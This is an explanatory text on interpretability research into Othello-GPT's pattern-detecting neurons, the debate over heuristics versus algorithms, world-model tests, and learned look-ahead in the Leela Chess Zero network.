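A single neuron can check a pattern. Suppose that each of the three conditions for C3 adds 2 to a neuron's input when it holds, and that a fixed offset subtracts 5. The input is then 1 if all three conditions hold and −1 if only two do. The activation function, GELU, turns these into 0.84 and −0.16. If the neuron's output vector points towards the logit for C3, the neuron raises C3's score when the pattern is on the board and does almost nothing otherwise. (The numbers are invented.)

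Nanda found a neuron of roughly this kind, number 1393 in the sixth layer, which led him to the mine/yours coding. Its input weights match the pattern "C0 empty, D1 yours, E2 mine", and its output raises the score of C0. The three squares are neighbours on a diagonal (Nanda's numbering starts at 0).

The match is imperfect, though. The directions that encode the board account for only 64% of the neuron's input. Almost all of the neuron's strongest activations came from positions with the pattern, but its activation was negative in many other positions with the pattern. Its activation therefore seems to depend on another condition, which Nanda did not identify. The neuron also slightly raises the score of D1, which is odd because D1 is occupied whenever the pattern is present.

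In 2024, researchers searched all the MLP neurons for pattern detectors. They counted a neuron as active when its activation passed a threshold, and compared each neuron's activity with the patterns present in 60,000 board positions. Many neurons responded to several patterns, so the researchers scored each neuron against a group of patterns. To score well, a neuron had to be active whenever any pattern in its group was present and inactive when none was. They accepted only groups whose patterns all made the same move legal. Without this restriction, a neuron active in every position would have counted as an excellent detector of all the patterns together.

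The researchers found 610 neurons with an F1 score above 0.99. The single-move neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of all patterns at that threshold. When the researchers included all neurons and lowered the threshold to 0.9, coverage rose to 90.6%. If these percentages are out of all 1,036 patterns, they count 76 patterns that never occur, and the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the patterns that can occur.

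Each pattern involves only three to eight squares, and at any point in the game some squares don't affect the legal moves. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained their own Othello transformer and found that probes were more accurate on squares that affect the current legal moves than on other squares, and that this gap widened in deeper layers.

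Rofin and colleagues attribute the representation of squares that don't affect the next move to two indirect influences during training. Learning to predict the next move directly favors representing only the squares that affect that move. But later positions can use attention to look up information about the other squares, and the network uses the same weights at every position, so a square that matters at one point in the game gets represented at others too. When the researchers measured these influences over the course of training, the direct one was indistinguishable from zero for squares that did not affect the next move, while both indirect ones were positive.

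### Ablating the pattern neurons

A neuron might respond to a pattern without contributing to the prediction. The 2024 researchers therefore ablated each pattern neuron in games that contained one of its patterns. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the neuron's move by 1.5% on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03%. (They found few pattern neurons in the first three layers.)

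These figures must be percentage points, because the probabilities add up to 100% and a loss of 1.5 points spread over the 60 other tokens gives each of them about 0.025. A legal move typically has a probability of about 14%, so removing one neuron lowers that probability by roughly a tenth. The pattern neurons do promote their moves, but if the network relied on a single neuron for each pattern, removing that neuron would have eliminated nearly all of the move's probability.

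Nanda's experiment on neuron 1393 gave a similar result. He took two 30-move sequences that differed only in the last move, which made C0 a legal next move after one sequence and illegal after the other. He picked the neurons that differed most between the two runs and copied their activations, one neuron at a time, from the run where C0 was illegal into the run where it was legal. C0 still looked legal each time, so no single neuron was necessary. When he copied in the other direction, neuron 1393 alone restored 75% of the difference in C0's score.

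### The last layer pushes legal moves down

Ablation had the opposite effect in the last layer, where removing a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 percentage points, which would roughly double the probability of a typical legal move. The output weights of these neurons almost all point strongly against the logit of the move whose patterns they detect, so the neurons lower a move's score when they activate for a legal move.

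The researchers' proposed reason, which they did not test, is that training on random games rewards the network for giving all legal moves the same probability. Simply adding up detected patterns would instead favor moves that are legal along more lines. If each pattern added 5 to a move's logit, a move legal along two lines would get 10 and a move legal along one line would get 5. The softmax would then make the first move e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable as the second. Neurons that lower the scores of moves that match several patterns could even this out.

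Nanda had guessed at a different reason, that the last MLP mostly compensates for the dropout used in training. In each of his two original runs, one neuron in the last layer strongly lowered C0's score. When he copied in neuron 1393, both of these neurons became much weaker, and C0's score rose by far more than neuron 1393 contributed directly.

Evening out the legal moves can't fully explain Nanda's result, because C0 was illegal in one of the two runs and a neuron still pushed it down. But his guess rests on one pair of sequences, and other evidence suggests that redundancy doesn't require dropout. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* trained a much smaller Othello network, with 1.2 million parameters, without dropout. The paper traced what activated one of the network's features and still found many contributors with the same or nearly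 the same meaning.

The last MLP of that smaller network also contains features such as "B3 is legal", which raise the logit of the corresponding move. So an Othello network doesn't have to learn a last layer that lowers the logits of legal moves. Training a full-size Othello-GPT without dropout would help distinguish the two explanations, since neurons that only compensate for dropout should then disappear.

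### Shortcuts, move numbers and errors

Some neurons, such as neuron 18 in the first layer, respond mainly to how far the game has gone, regardless of the moves played. The 2024 researchers called them "clock neurons" and found evidence that they read the signal that marks each move's place in the sequence.

The move number helps predict which squares are legal. Discs spread outwards from the centre, so nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves, but edges and corners become more likely to be legal later. A network could therefore raise or lower the scores of whole groups of squares based on the move number alone. The researchers did not establish that Othello-GPT uses its clock neurons this way.

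They noticed another possible shortcut when they applied the network's final map to the activations after each layer. The scores of legal moves rose gradually through the network, and empty squares next to a disc tended to score higher than other illegal squares. Every legal move is next to a disc, so checking for a neighbouring disc is a reasonable first approximation, but many squares next to a disc are illegal.

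If the network relies on rules that are only usually right, it should make occasional mistakes. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 885 of the games were legal throughout, which works out to roughly one illegal move in every 500. The 7.1% risk they report by move 58 builds up over the whole game. The 2024 researchers suggested that the errors come from rare positions that the network's rules handle badly, but they did not trace any error to particular neurons.

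Cao and colleagues also inserted illegal moves into games and trained a linear probe on the activations after the sixth layer to tell whether the latest move was legal. The probe was right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information about whether the latest move was legal, although the network never saw an illegal move in training. This doesn't show how the network identifies legal moves before they are played, and Cao and colleagues did not test whether it uses the information.

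### Describing neurons with decision trees

The 2024 search looked for neurons that matched a known list of patterns. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* starts from the neurons and looks for the simplest rule that predicts when each one is active. Each rule is a decision tree, a series of yes/no checks in which the answers so far determine the next check, ending in a predicted activation.

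The checks could use 320 facts about a position, five for each of the 64 squares: whether it was mine, yours or empty, whether the latest move was played there, and whether that move had flipped it. The researchers trained the trees on 6,000 games and limited them to a depth of four, so each tree could make at most four checks in any position and give at most 16 different predictions.

They scored each tree with R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree accounts for:

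R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect tree has an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives an R² of 0. In the sixth layer, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had trees with an R² above 0.7. This cutoff is fairly generous, since a tree can pass it while leaving almost 30% of the variation unexplained.

The researchers also tried predicting activations with a weighted sum of a few of the same facts, which worked less well. One would expect this of pattern neurons, because a pattern requires several conditions to hold at once, while a weighted sum adds something for each condition separately.

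Each path through a neuron's tree that ends in a high activation is a list of conditions joined by "and". The neuron's full description joins these lists with "or". The rule for legal moves has the same structure. The researchers built a tool that takes a pattern, such as "C0 empty, D1 yours, E2 mine", and lists the neurons whose trees predict high activation for it.

The depth limit may make some neurons look less regular than they are. A pattern with n opposing discs has n + 2 conditions, so four checks can fully describe only patterns with one or two opposing discs, which make up 596 of the 1,036 patterns counted above. The other 440 need at least five checks, and the paper acknowledges that its trees may capture neurons that detect them poorly. Long patterns are probably rarer in actual games, so the limit may affect the scores only slightly.

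### Replacing neurons with their trees

A tree that predicts a neuron's activation well should be able to replace the neuron. To test this, the researchers replaced each neuron that passed the 0.7 cutoff with its tree's output. They did this in a growing number of layers, starting from the first layer in one set of runs and working back from the seventh in another. The network's accuracy at predicting legal moves stayed high, and its output probabilities stayed close to the originals.

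When they instead removed these neurons or fixed them at their average activations, accuracy dropped sharply, especially for neurons in the sixth and seventh layers. So the model's accuracy depends on these neurons, and the trees reproduce most of their contribution.

But the resulting network can't run on its own. The trees need to be given the contents of each square, so a separate program had to replay the game's moves and supply them. The substitute therefore skips the hardest part of the original computation, which is working out the board. In the early layers, where the original network hasn't finished doing this, a tree could even supply information that the original neuron did not have.

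The researchers also trained trees on the board state that probes decoded from the network's activations, and these trees predicted the neurons about as well. This suggests that the network's own board representation could supply the trees' input, but the replacement experiment did not use these trees.

The experiment also left all the attention heads, the neurons below the cutoff and the whole last layer unchanged. The researchers excluded the last layer because it appears to clean up the final output and simple rules do not explain it well.

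The accuracy measure is also lenient, because it requires only that the top-scored moves be the legal ones. In one example from the paper's ablation experiments, the logit of the legal move D1 fell from 8.56 to 4.05, which was still above the illegal moves' logits of about 2.19. The prediction therefore counted as correct, although D1 had become about 90 times less probable relative to moves whose scores had not changed. This makes the small change in output probabilities better evidence for the trees than the high accuracy.

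### Ablating the neurons for one pattern

If the trees describe the neurons correctly, switching off the neurons for one pattern should reduce a move's probability when that pattern makes the move legal, and have much less effect when a different pattern makes it legal. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers tested this with two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly made one pattern the target and the other the control.

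Their tool listed the neurons for the target pattern. To make the comparison fairer, they used a control pattern equally far from the centre of the board. From 500 test games, they collected positions with the target but not the control, and positions with the control but not the target. They then set the listed neurons to zero in both groups.

The table gives the results for all 60 squares and for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4. The last three rows show the share of cases in which the move's probability fell below a given fraction of its original value.

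| Effect on the move | All squares, target | All squares, control | Outside centre, target | Outside centre, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability (points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Below 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 5% of original | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

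Outside the central 4 × 4, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of target cases and 0.76% of control cases. This roughly tenfold difference is good evidence that the trees identify neurons that help turn a particular pattern into a legal move. The weaker results near the centre suggest that more of the neurons there are involved in several patterns.

However, the absolute effect is small. In about two thirds of the target cases outside the centre, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. In Nanda's figures for the unedited network, legal and illegal moves are about 9 apart on a logarithmic scale, so an average fall of 1.85 is only about a fifth of that gap. If the network relied only on the listed neurons to treat the move as legal, switching them off should have made the move about as improbable as any other illegal move.

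The test's design may be part of the reason. The researchers excluded positions with both the target and the control pattern, but each playable square has at least 13 other patterns. When one of these was also present, the move was legal regardless of the target pattern, so predicting it was still correct. The researchers themselves conclude that the network has other ways of predicting legal moves that their method misses.

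The neurons aren't fully specific to their target patterns either. In the control cases, where the target pattern was absent, switching them off still lowered the move's probability by 3.1 percentage points, half the drop in the target cases. This fits the 2024 finding that many neurons detect a group of patterns for the same move.

### What remains unexplained

Simple rules work best in the sixth and seventh layers, but 1,135 of the sixth layer's 2,048 neurons still fell short of the cutoff. Nearly every pattern has at least one neuron that detects it, even though most neurons lack a good description. Some of these neurons may detect long patterns, while others may respond to quantities that vary continuously or contribute only in combination with other neurons. The paper's method examines one neuron at a time, so it would miss a computation spread over a group.

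Redundancy makes it hard to tell how much any neuron contributes. If the model still predicts a move after researchers ablate its pattern neurons, undiscovered detectors may be picking up the same pattern, or the last layer may be compensating by lowering the move's score less. The model could also be using a shortcut that does not depend on the pattern. The ablations did not distinguish between these possibilities, because the researchers measured only the final output and let the rest of the network respond to the change.

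The last layer is the least understood. Nanda measured how much each part of the network directly separated the scores of legal and illegal moves, and found the largest contributions in the MLPs of the sixth and seventh layers and the attention heads of the last. One head in the last layer stood out when he copied heads between his two runs, but he could not work out what it did. There are two proposed explanations for why the last MLP tends to lower the scores of legal moves, but no decisive test of them. Researchers can therefore explain many of the signals that reach the last layer, but not how it turns them into nearly equal probabilities for the legal moves.

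## Whether a large set of local rules counts as an algorithm

Many of Othello-GPT's neurons follow short rules about a few squares. Researchers disagree about whether these rules together form an algorithm (a procedure with a short description that covers every case) or a bag of heuristics. A bag of heuristics is a long list of local rules that are each often right, and whose errors mostly cancel when the network adds their outputs together.

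Chawla and colleagues define Othello by a starting board, an update rule and a validation rule, which together would fit on a page of code. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay that recommends studying networks in terms of heuristics, defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data.

The two labels differ in both length and correctness, but length doesn't determine correctness. The list of 1,036 patterns that make a move legal is long but contains no errors, whereas the short rule "a move is legal if its square is empty and next to a disc" is often wrong.

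According to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, an algorithmic explanation gives the sequence of operations that a network performs on information and leaves out the engineering details. It should identify reusable parts, so that changing one has systematic effects across many inputs. A neuron that checks one line of squares can be reused across games, but not for other lines on the board.

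### The argument for a bag of heuristics

The researchers who searched for pattern neurons in 2024 concluded that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. Their best guess was that the network has nothing more general, but they said they could not rule out a succinct algorithm alongside the rules. They based their view on several observations, some of which are stronger evidence than others.

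The most direct example of a heuristic is the A4 rule, which assumes that certain discs have flipped without checking who owns them. It is a heuristic in the sense of being local and also in the sense of being sometimes wrong. But it is only one rule, and researchers have traced it only in part.

The network's reading of a square also swings between layers, which fits competing rules but would fit gradual refinement as well.

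For legal moves, the researchers found neurons that detect patterns for particular squares, which together cover most of the possible patterns. This supports the claim that the rules are local, but not that they are unreliable, because many of these neurons track their patterns almost perfectly.

A network with millions of parameters occasionally makes illegal Othello moves, which a simple program for the game never does. This is evidence that the network isn't carrying out an exact algorithm without error, but it could still be following a sound procedure with slightly imprecise weights. Researchers would need to trace illegal moves to their causes to distinguish this explanation from the heuristics account, under which errors should cluster in positions where particular rules give wrong answers.

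The researchers also pointed out that the network has ample capacity to store separate rules. A network of the same size can learn chess, which has a far larger game tree.

These observations make a reasonable case that local rules account for much of the model's computation. Calling the rules "independent" is harder to defend, because the neuron behind the A4 rule depends on another neuron to check whether B4 is occupied. The search method also favors finding local rules. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* concedes that simple heuristics are easier for researchers to find than complex structures, and that anything can be decomposed into heuristics if there is no limit on their number. The claim that the model uses a set of heuristics is therefore meaningful only if the set is limited in some way, for example by requiring that people can understand every rule in it.

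One candidate for the succinct part of the computation is the copying circuit that Maar proposed, in which an attention head carries the ownership of discs forward from earlier moves. This is one operation for the whole board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* calls such circuits global and explicitly not rule-based, and does not analyze them. If they account for a large share of the network's computation, the network combines a general operation with local rules.

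### A parallel algorithm can look like unrelated checks

In the online discussion of the 2024 findings, one reader objected that any fast parallel computation looks like a set of local checks when its internal steps are examined, and gave the example of a circuit that adds two binary numbers.

At school, people add from right to left and carry as they go, so the number of steps grows with the number of digits. A circuit of fixed depth can't wait for each carry, so it works out all of them at once. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in position i, counting from 0 on the right. A position generates a carry if both digits are 1, and passes one along if at least one of them is:

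gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ

pᵢ = aᵢ OR bᵢ

A carry reaches position i if some position j to its right generates one and every position in between passes it along:

cᵢ = OR over all j < i of (gⱼ AND pⱼ₊₁ AND … AND pᵢ₋₁)

For 0111 + 0001, position 0 generates a carry and positions 1 and 2 pass it along, so the carry reaches position 3 and the sum is 1000.

Adding two eight-digit numbers takes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 of these AND checks. Someone who examined the circuit gate by gate would find overlapping checks, each on a short run of digits, and no single part that does the addition. The checks resemble the patterns for legal moves in Othello, where an unbroken run of opposing discs must end in one of the player's own.

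Circuit theory has a criterion for when such a collection is an algorithm. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so a method for numbers of any length corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each length. Without further conditions, the circuits could have nothing in common, and the family could even "solve" problems that no program can, because each circuit could have the right answers built in. Theorists call a family uniform if a single program can generate all its circuits. The adder is uniform because the formula for cᵢ produces the checks for any number of digits.

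The 1,036 Othello patterns also count as an algorithm, because one instruction generates them all: for every square, direction and number of opposing discs, add a check if the line fits on the board. The same instruction works for a board of any size.

Othello-GPT, however, is a single circuit for a single board size, and a program can generate any single circuit by listing its parts. Strict uniformity therefore can't determine whether the network's rules count as an algorithm. A more useful test is whether a program much shorter than the list of rules could generate them.

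One way to find out whether the rules have a short summary is to compare rules that should match. Othello's starting position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either diagonal, so A4 has a counterpart on each of the other three edges. If the neurons for these four squares respond to corresponding parts of the board with similar weights, one description covers all four. If one neuron responds to two squares, another to only one, and a third also to the move number, the rules have no short summary.

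The evidence on this is thin. The ablations in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* covered all 60 playable squares, so pattern detection isn't confined to a few places, but their effects were less specific near the centre. Lee and colleagues found that the network stores the board in a regular way. They edited squares by swapping one content vector for another, with the same pair of vectors for every square, and the predicted moves changed as they should with almost no errors. But the network could store the board in a regular format and still use irregular rules to work out what each square contains.

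The objection works well for legal moves, where the rules are nearly exact and a short program generates the patterns they detect. It works less well for computing the board because the A4 rule, unlike the adder's checks, is sometimes wrong. A short program might still generate thousands of similar rules. The network would then have a short procedure that doesn't cover every case, which fits neither definition.

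### Eight layers may allow nothing neater

Another reader doubted that a network like Othello-GPT could hold a more algorithmic solution. With eight layers it can't finish one board before starting the next, so it has to work from boards that are only partly computed. Rules that are probably right are one natural form for these partial results. The reader also considered a network that finishes one half of the board before the other, but this would waste capacity whenever play stayed in one half.

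The reader also questioned whether general rules would save any of the network's capacity. A program can store one check and reuse it at each square in turn, but a network that has to check all squares at once needs a copy for each place where the pattern could occur. Sixty copies of a general rule may use as much capacity as 60 separate rules.

This objection accepts that the network uses a bag of heuristics. What it disputes is the suggestion that training missed something better.

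*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that transformers with few layers can represent any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Othello is such a machine, with a state for each board. So limited depth doesn't rule out an exact solution, but the proof doesn't show that one would fit into 25 million parameters. Four squares are always black or white and the other 60 can be black, white or empty, so there are up to 2⁴ × 3⁶⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁹, arrangements of the board, although many can't occur in a game.

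Someone could refute the objection by writing down weights for an exact solution of about the same size. Training experiments would give weaker evidence. If much deeper networks learned exact rules for flips and shallow ones did not, limited depth would be the likely reason for the heuristics. One participant in the discussion guessed that a network given the board directly would learn an exact procedure. If such a network still used unreliable rules, the depth limit on tracking the board could not explain them.

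### A smaller network might have to compress

The 2024 researchers worried that Othello-GPT is far too large for its task. A network with room for thousands of separate rules has little need to learn what they have in common, but a smaller one might need to. If so, the bag of heuristics would result from the network's size, and Othello-GPT would be a poor guide to language models, which have far more to learn relative to their capacity.

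A reader compared this to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general solution. The reader suggested training a narrow, deep network on a small but very varied set of games. Another reader instead expected larger networks to combine their heuristics into something more integrated.

The obvious test is to train networks of many sizes to the same accuracy and compare their rules. Compression would produce components that serve many squares and a list of rules that shrinks faster than the network does. Accuracy has to stay the same because a small network might do worse instead of compressing its rules. Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer network did worse, with about 95% of its moves legal. Small networks also tend to use the same neurons for several unrelated features, so their rules might be harder to see even if there are just as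 many.

Findings from small networks give this idea little support so far. The Othello network with 1.2 million parameters, about a twentieth of Othello-GPT's size, still had many features with the same or nearly the same meaning. It evidently had spare capacity, so networks may have to be much smaller before they are pressured to compress.

### Do the rules add up to one board?

Vafa and colleagues developed tests of whether the combined result of a network's local rules, whatever they are, behaves like a single board. The tests use only the network's predictions. They were prompted by a weakness in the usual test, which checks whether the top predicted move is legal.

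Their example is a simplified Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into any column that isn't full, and the game goes on until the board is full. A network that always gives every column the same probability uses no information about the board, yet its predictions are legal in more than 99% of states because the columns are almost never full.

Othello has the same problem on a smaller scale. Black can open with C4 or D3, and these moves lead to different boards. White's legal replies are C3, C5 and E3 in both cases, so White's next move can't show whether a network distinguishes the boards. Black's second move can show this because, if White plays C3, Black can play C2 after opening with C4 but not after opening with D3.

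The Myhill–Nerode theorem generalises this. If two states really differ, some continuation, possibly a long one, is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on the theorem.

The compression test uses two move sequences that reach the same board, such as C4 C3 D3 and D3 C3 C4. White's legal moves are then C5 and E3 in both games, and every later continuation is legal in both or in neither. The experimenters sample 30 continuations from the network after one sequence, using only moves with a probability above 1%. The network passes only if every one of those moves also has a probability above 1% after the other sequence.

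The distinction test compares two different boards using the shortest continuations that are legal from the first but not from the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts from the first board and rejects from the second. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct.

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained. A perfect score is 1.

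| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers then let each network play out games but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. When they replaced 10% of the moves, 97% of games stayed legal throughout for the network trained on random games, compared with 5% for the network trained on championship games. Using the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability, instead of a random one, made little difference to either result.

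The compression test, on which the championship network scored zero, is harsh for a network that imitates good players. Such a network may give a bad but legal move a probability of 1.1% after one sequence and 0.9% after another that leads to the same board. If the threshold lies between the two, the network fails even if it represents the board perfectly. Balogh and Jelasity criticise this dependence on a threshold. But the championship network did just as badly in the experiment with replaced moves, which uses no threshold, so whatever board representation it has is unreliable in unusual games.

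For the random-game network, the scores count against a strong reading of the heuristics claim. Balogh and Jelasity describe the 2024 findings as showing that Othello-GPT's implicit world model is fragmented. The rules may be fragmented, but together they almost always produce equivalent output for different move sequences that reach the same board. However, most of the boards tested probably came from the opening, because the test used boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached, and random games soon diverge.

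The scores don't show that the network uses an algorithm either, because a large bag of heuristics will pass the same tests if their errors cancel well enough.

### What carries over to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trained network generalises based on the board position when it learns something new from a few examples. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games, including a 12-layer transformer whose top move was legal 99.9% of the time.

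In each of 100 trials, the researchers randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, so move sequences that reached the same board shared a label. They trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, then tested it on other sequences. Within a trial, a network that generalises by board should give the same answer for sequences that reach the same board, and often different answers for sequences that reach different boards. The researchers scored both tendencies from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

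The table compares the transformer with one of the same design that was not trained on Othello. The last three rows come from a separate experiment, in which the networks learned to answer simple questions about the board.

| Measure | No Othello training | Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same answer | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different boards, different answers | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy: which colour has more discs | 0.754 | 0.956 |
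| Accuracy: which half holds more black discs | 0.855 | 0.965 |
| Accuracy: balance of discs on the edges | 0.967 | 0.996 |

Training on Othello did not make the transformer more consistent about identical boards, and it made different boards harder to tell apart. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network groups boards by their legal next moves. In support, the score for telling boards apart was 0.458 when the two boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they did not. The score was lower for boards with the same legal moves in all five kinds of network.

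They also trained Mamba, a network of another design, to write out the full board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the real one, so it had recovered "enough of" the board to get the next move right.

Rofin and colleagues offer a possible reason. They trained a "myopic" Othello network, in which each position in the sequence learns only from its own next-move prediction, not from later ones. Probes recovered the board much less accurately from this network than from a normally trained one. Predicting the next move may therefore explain only part of the board representation, with the rest helping to predict later moves. But the myopic network also trained less stably and never predicted moves as well, so its weaker board representation could have other causes.

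### The probes against the transfer tests

These results seem to conflict with the probes, which read almost every square correctly from Othello-GPT's activations. Each side has a good reply.

Vafa and colleagues can answer that a probe is trained to find whatever its labels specify. Many summaries of a game may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which of them the network relies on. Their 2024 work tested a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan. A linear probe read the current intersection with 99% accuracy, but the network passed the compression test only half the time. A network's predictions can therefore depend on the route taken even when the current intersection is almost perfectly readable. Editing experiments partly answer this objection for Othello-GPT by showing that the board representation affects the moves, but they don't show that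 a network would use it for anything else.

One possible objection to the random-label test is that it penalises a good representation. If a network stores the board perfectly, one square at a time, two boards that differ by one disc have very similar activations, and after 100 examples the network will tend to give them the same answer. Untrained networks may do better at telling boards apart simply because their activations don't reflect that similarity. The test also covered a narrow range of positions. All the sequences were whole or partial versions of 210 ten-move openings, which used the same ten moves in different orders.

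The same problem affects the comparison by legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves probably differ by fewer discs on average, which would make them harder to tell apart even if legal moves played no special role. Comparing pairs that differ by the same number of discs would separate the two explanations.

The results on the three questions about the board support the defenders. The trained transformer's accuracy on which colour has more discs rose from 75.4% to 95.6%, and neither the legal moves nor the list of occupied squares determines the answer. A network needs information about flips across the whole board to do this well, so the transformer had learned more than it needed to predict the next move.

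## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead that does not settle the move

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine. Its neural network receives the current position as input, so unlike Othello-GPT, it doesn't have to work out the board. The open question is how it chooses a move.

### How Leela works

Most interpretability research on Leela concerns a transformer with 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads, and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Published parameter counts for this version range from about 95 million to 109 million, roughly four times as many as Othello-GPT has. Each of the 64 squares is a token with its own residual stream, and attention can carry information between any two squares. Leela's input labels each piece as the player's own or the opponent's, which is the mine/yours coding that Othello-GPT had to learn.

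The network has two outputs. The value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The policy output gives each legal move a probability. It turns the final activations of each square into two vectors, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there, and scores a move from square a to square b as

score(a → b) = start(a) · end(b)

A fixed filter then removes the illegal moves, so Leela doesn't have to predict legality.

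During a game, the engine uses both outputs to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the search follows, at each position, the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c grows slowly with the number of visits. The search therefore favours moves that have led to high-value positions so far, and moves with a high policy probability that it has rarely tried. The engine plays the move with the most visits.

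Leela trains on games that the engine plays against itself. For each position, training pushes the policy output towards the share of visits that each move received in the search, and the value output towards the result of the game. The network thus learns to approximate, in a single run, the outcome of a search over hundreds of positions. This is a reason to expect some look-ahead inside the network, but training rewards the right output regardless of how the network computes it.

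Leela is strong even without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report that a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess using only its policy output. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested a newer version with 191 million parameters on 10,000 puzzles. Playing the policy's top move solved 93.5%. Running the network on the position after each legal move and choosing the move with the best value solved 97.2%, but took about 20 times as much computation. So even in this stronger network, the policy output misses some moves that one step of search outside the network finds.

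### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Before anyone tested Leela for look-ahead, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method Leela follows (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up these concepts by imitating people.

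McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes throughout AlphaZero's network, and at many points in its training, to detect chess concepts. These ranged from whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to a full evaluation of the position. The probes predicted many of the concepts more accurately from the activations than from the input, which suggests that the network computes relevant information. They also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from sets of concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the worth of the pieces on the board. King safety and mobility became important only much later.

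McGrath and colleagues caution that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Most of the concepts they probed for describe the current position, so finding them doesn't show whether the network takes later moves into account.

### Testing Leela for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues used Leela without its search, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single run of the network. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They count each turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

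They wanted positions that are hard to solve with simple heuristics, so they compared Leela with a network of only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the dataset if it met three conditions:

- The small network gave none of the player's moves in the line more than 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

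About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move, and its choice of the knight move should depend on that information.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. For each puzzle they made an altered position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They picked alterations that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the small network, since these should disturb sophisticated computations more than simple ones. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations of one square, after one layer, with those from the altered position. They measured the effect on the winning move's probability, p, in log odds:

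log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Leela has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. In the early layers, patching had the largest effect on the square where the two positions differed. In the last layers, it was the destination of the first move (g6 in the example), as expected from how the policy output scores moves. In between, the destination of the third move (h4) became important. Patching that square after layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues found that the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

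Information about the third move must reach the first move's destination to affect the first move's score, and one attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), seems to carry much of it. In 29.8% of puzzles, the head's largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's destination to the first's. Zeroing this weight, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

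Other heads appear to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer lines, they blocked the heads matching the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of its destination square. For a rook move to h4, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the rook's starting square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking information from a random square instead, had little effect.

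Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move's destination. Let h(y) be the activations at square y, and let t be the destination of the first move. Apart from a constant, the probe scores each square as

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t))

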